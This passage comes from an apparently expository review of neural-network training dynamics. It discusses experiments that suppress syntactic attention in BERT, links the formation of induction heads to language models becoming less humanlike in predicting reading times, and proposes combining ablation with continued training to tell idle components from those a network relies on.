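Brief suppression gave the model a small advantage at step 100,000, which had disappeared by step 300,000. The model therefore doesn't need syntactic attention in its first 3,000 steps. This result is little evidence about whether it needs the mature structure, because the suppression ended about 17,000 steps before the usual spike. Once the penalty was removed, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual.

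Longer suppression had more lasting effects. At around step 6,000, the loss of the suppressed models suddenly began to fall faster, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words. Models released well after this point never showed the sharp spike in syntactic attention. Models released while the alternative was forming performed worst on every measure at step 100,000.

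A brief intervention can also have a lasting effect on a model's predictions without making them better or worse overall. At step 300,000, models trained with and without brief suppression had about the same loss, but their predictions differed more than those of two ordinary models with different seeds. Their internal representations had by then become about as similar as those of two ordinary models.

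These runs don't test whether syntactic attention becomes a vestige, because the penalty always started at step 0 and so never acted on a model that already had both syntactic attention and grammatical ability. Starting the penalty at step 50,000 would be equivalent to Ranadive and colleagues' late suppression. A lasting drop in grammar scores would then mean that BERT still needed syntactic attention. If the scores held, syntactic attention would be dispensable by that stage, though the model might still use it.

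The penalty may also have removed more than syntactic attention. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so a model that avoids attending to them may also lose much of its access to nearby text. The suppressed models did attend less to the nearest words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a factor closely tied to syntactic attention could have caused the effects. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

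### When the early structure changes what comes next

A more recent experiment on language models suggests that a structure can affect the final network mainly through what forms after it during training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) studied how well the probability a model assigns to each word predicts how long people take to read it. These predictions improve early in training, then level off or get worse, although the model's loss continues to fall.

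The turning point came at very different times in different models, but in three of the four sets of reading data it closely followed the formation of induction heads and heads with syntactic attention. If the heads themselves made the model less humanlike, removing them should improve its match to the reading data.

The ablations gave mixed results. In Pythia 70M after 2 billion training tokens, removing the heads that did the most induction tended to improve the match with one set of reading data. The relation was weak in other models and on other data, and sometimes reversed in small two-layer models. However, suppressing the specialised heads with a penalty during pretraining reduced the later decline.

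Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the formation of these heads changes the course of later learning, and that further training then causes the damage. But they removed one head at a time, so redundancy or self-repair might have hidden an effect that many heads share. The penalty might also have slowed other kinds of learning. Removing all the specialised heads together at several checkpoints would help rule out redundancy among them.

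If the conclusion is right, an early structure can still influence a network after the structure has disappeared. A final network that never formed the structure would then differ from an ordinary one, even if no trace of the structure remained in the ordinary one.

### Other routes to the same result

Good performance without a structure does not show that the structure is idle in ordinary networks, because training can find another route when one is blocked. For example, Singh and colleagues switched off the heads that an image network usually uses for in-context learning, and kept them off throughout training. The network learned in-context learning with other heads. This does not mean that the usual heads do nothing when they are left on.

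The same applies to class-selective neurons. A ResNet-50 penalised for class selectivity from epoch 1 has 89 epochs to reorganise, so its good accuracy shows that a network can perform well with less selectivity, but an ordinary ResNet-50 might still be using its selective neurons at epoch 90.

If permanently suppressing the early structure makes the final network worse, the reason is also ambiguous. The network might lack something that an ordinary network still uses, or it might have missed a stage that later learning depends on. In the second case, the structure could be completely unused by the end of ordinary training.

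Combining the two methods at a late checkpoint would narrow this down. Researchers could ablate the component in one copy of the network with all other weights fixed. In another copy, they could keep the component switched off while training continued and record how long performance took to recover. They would run both tests on components of similar size that are known to be in use, as a baseline.

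If ablating a component doesn't hurt performance even with possible backups frozen, the component is probably idle on the inputs tested. If ablation hurts performance but the network recovers almost at once, the network may only have needed to remove something that had been offsetting the component's effect. Ablating both together would confirm this. If recovery takes as long as it does for components in use, that would suggest the network had been relying on the component and had to learn a replacement.
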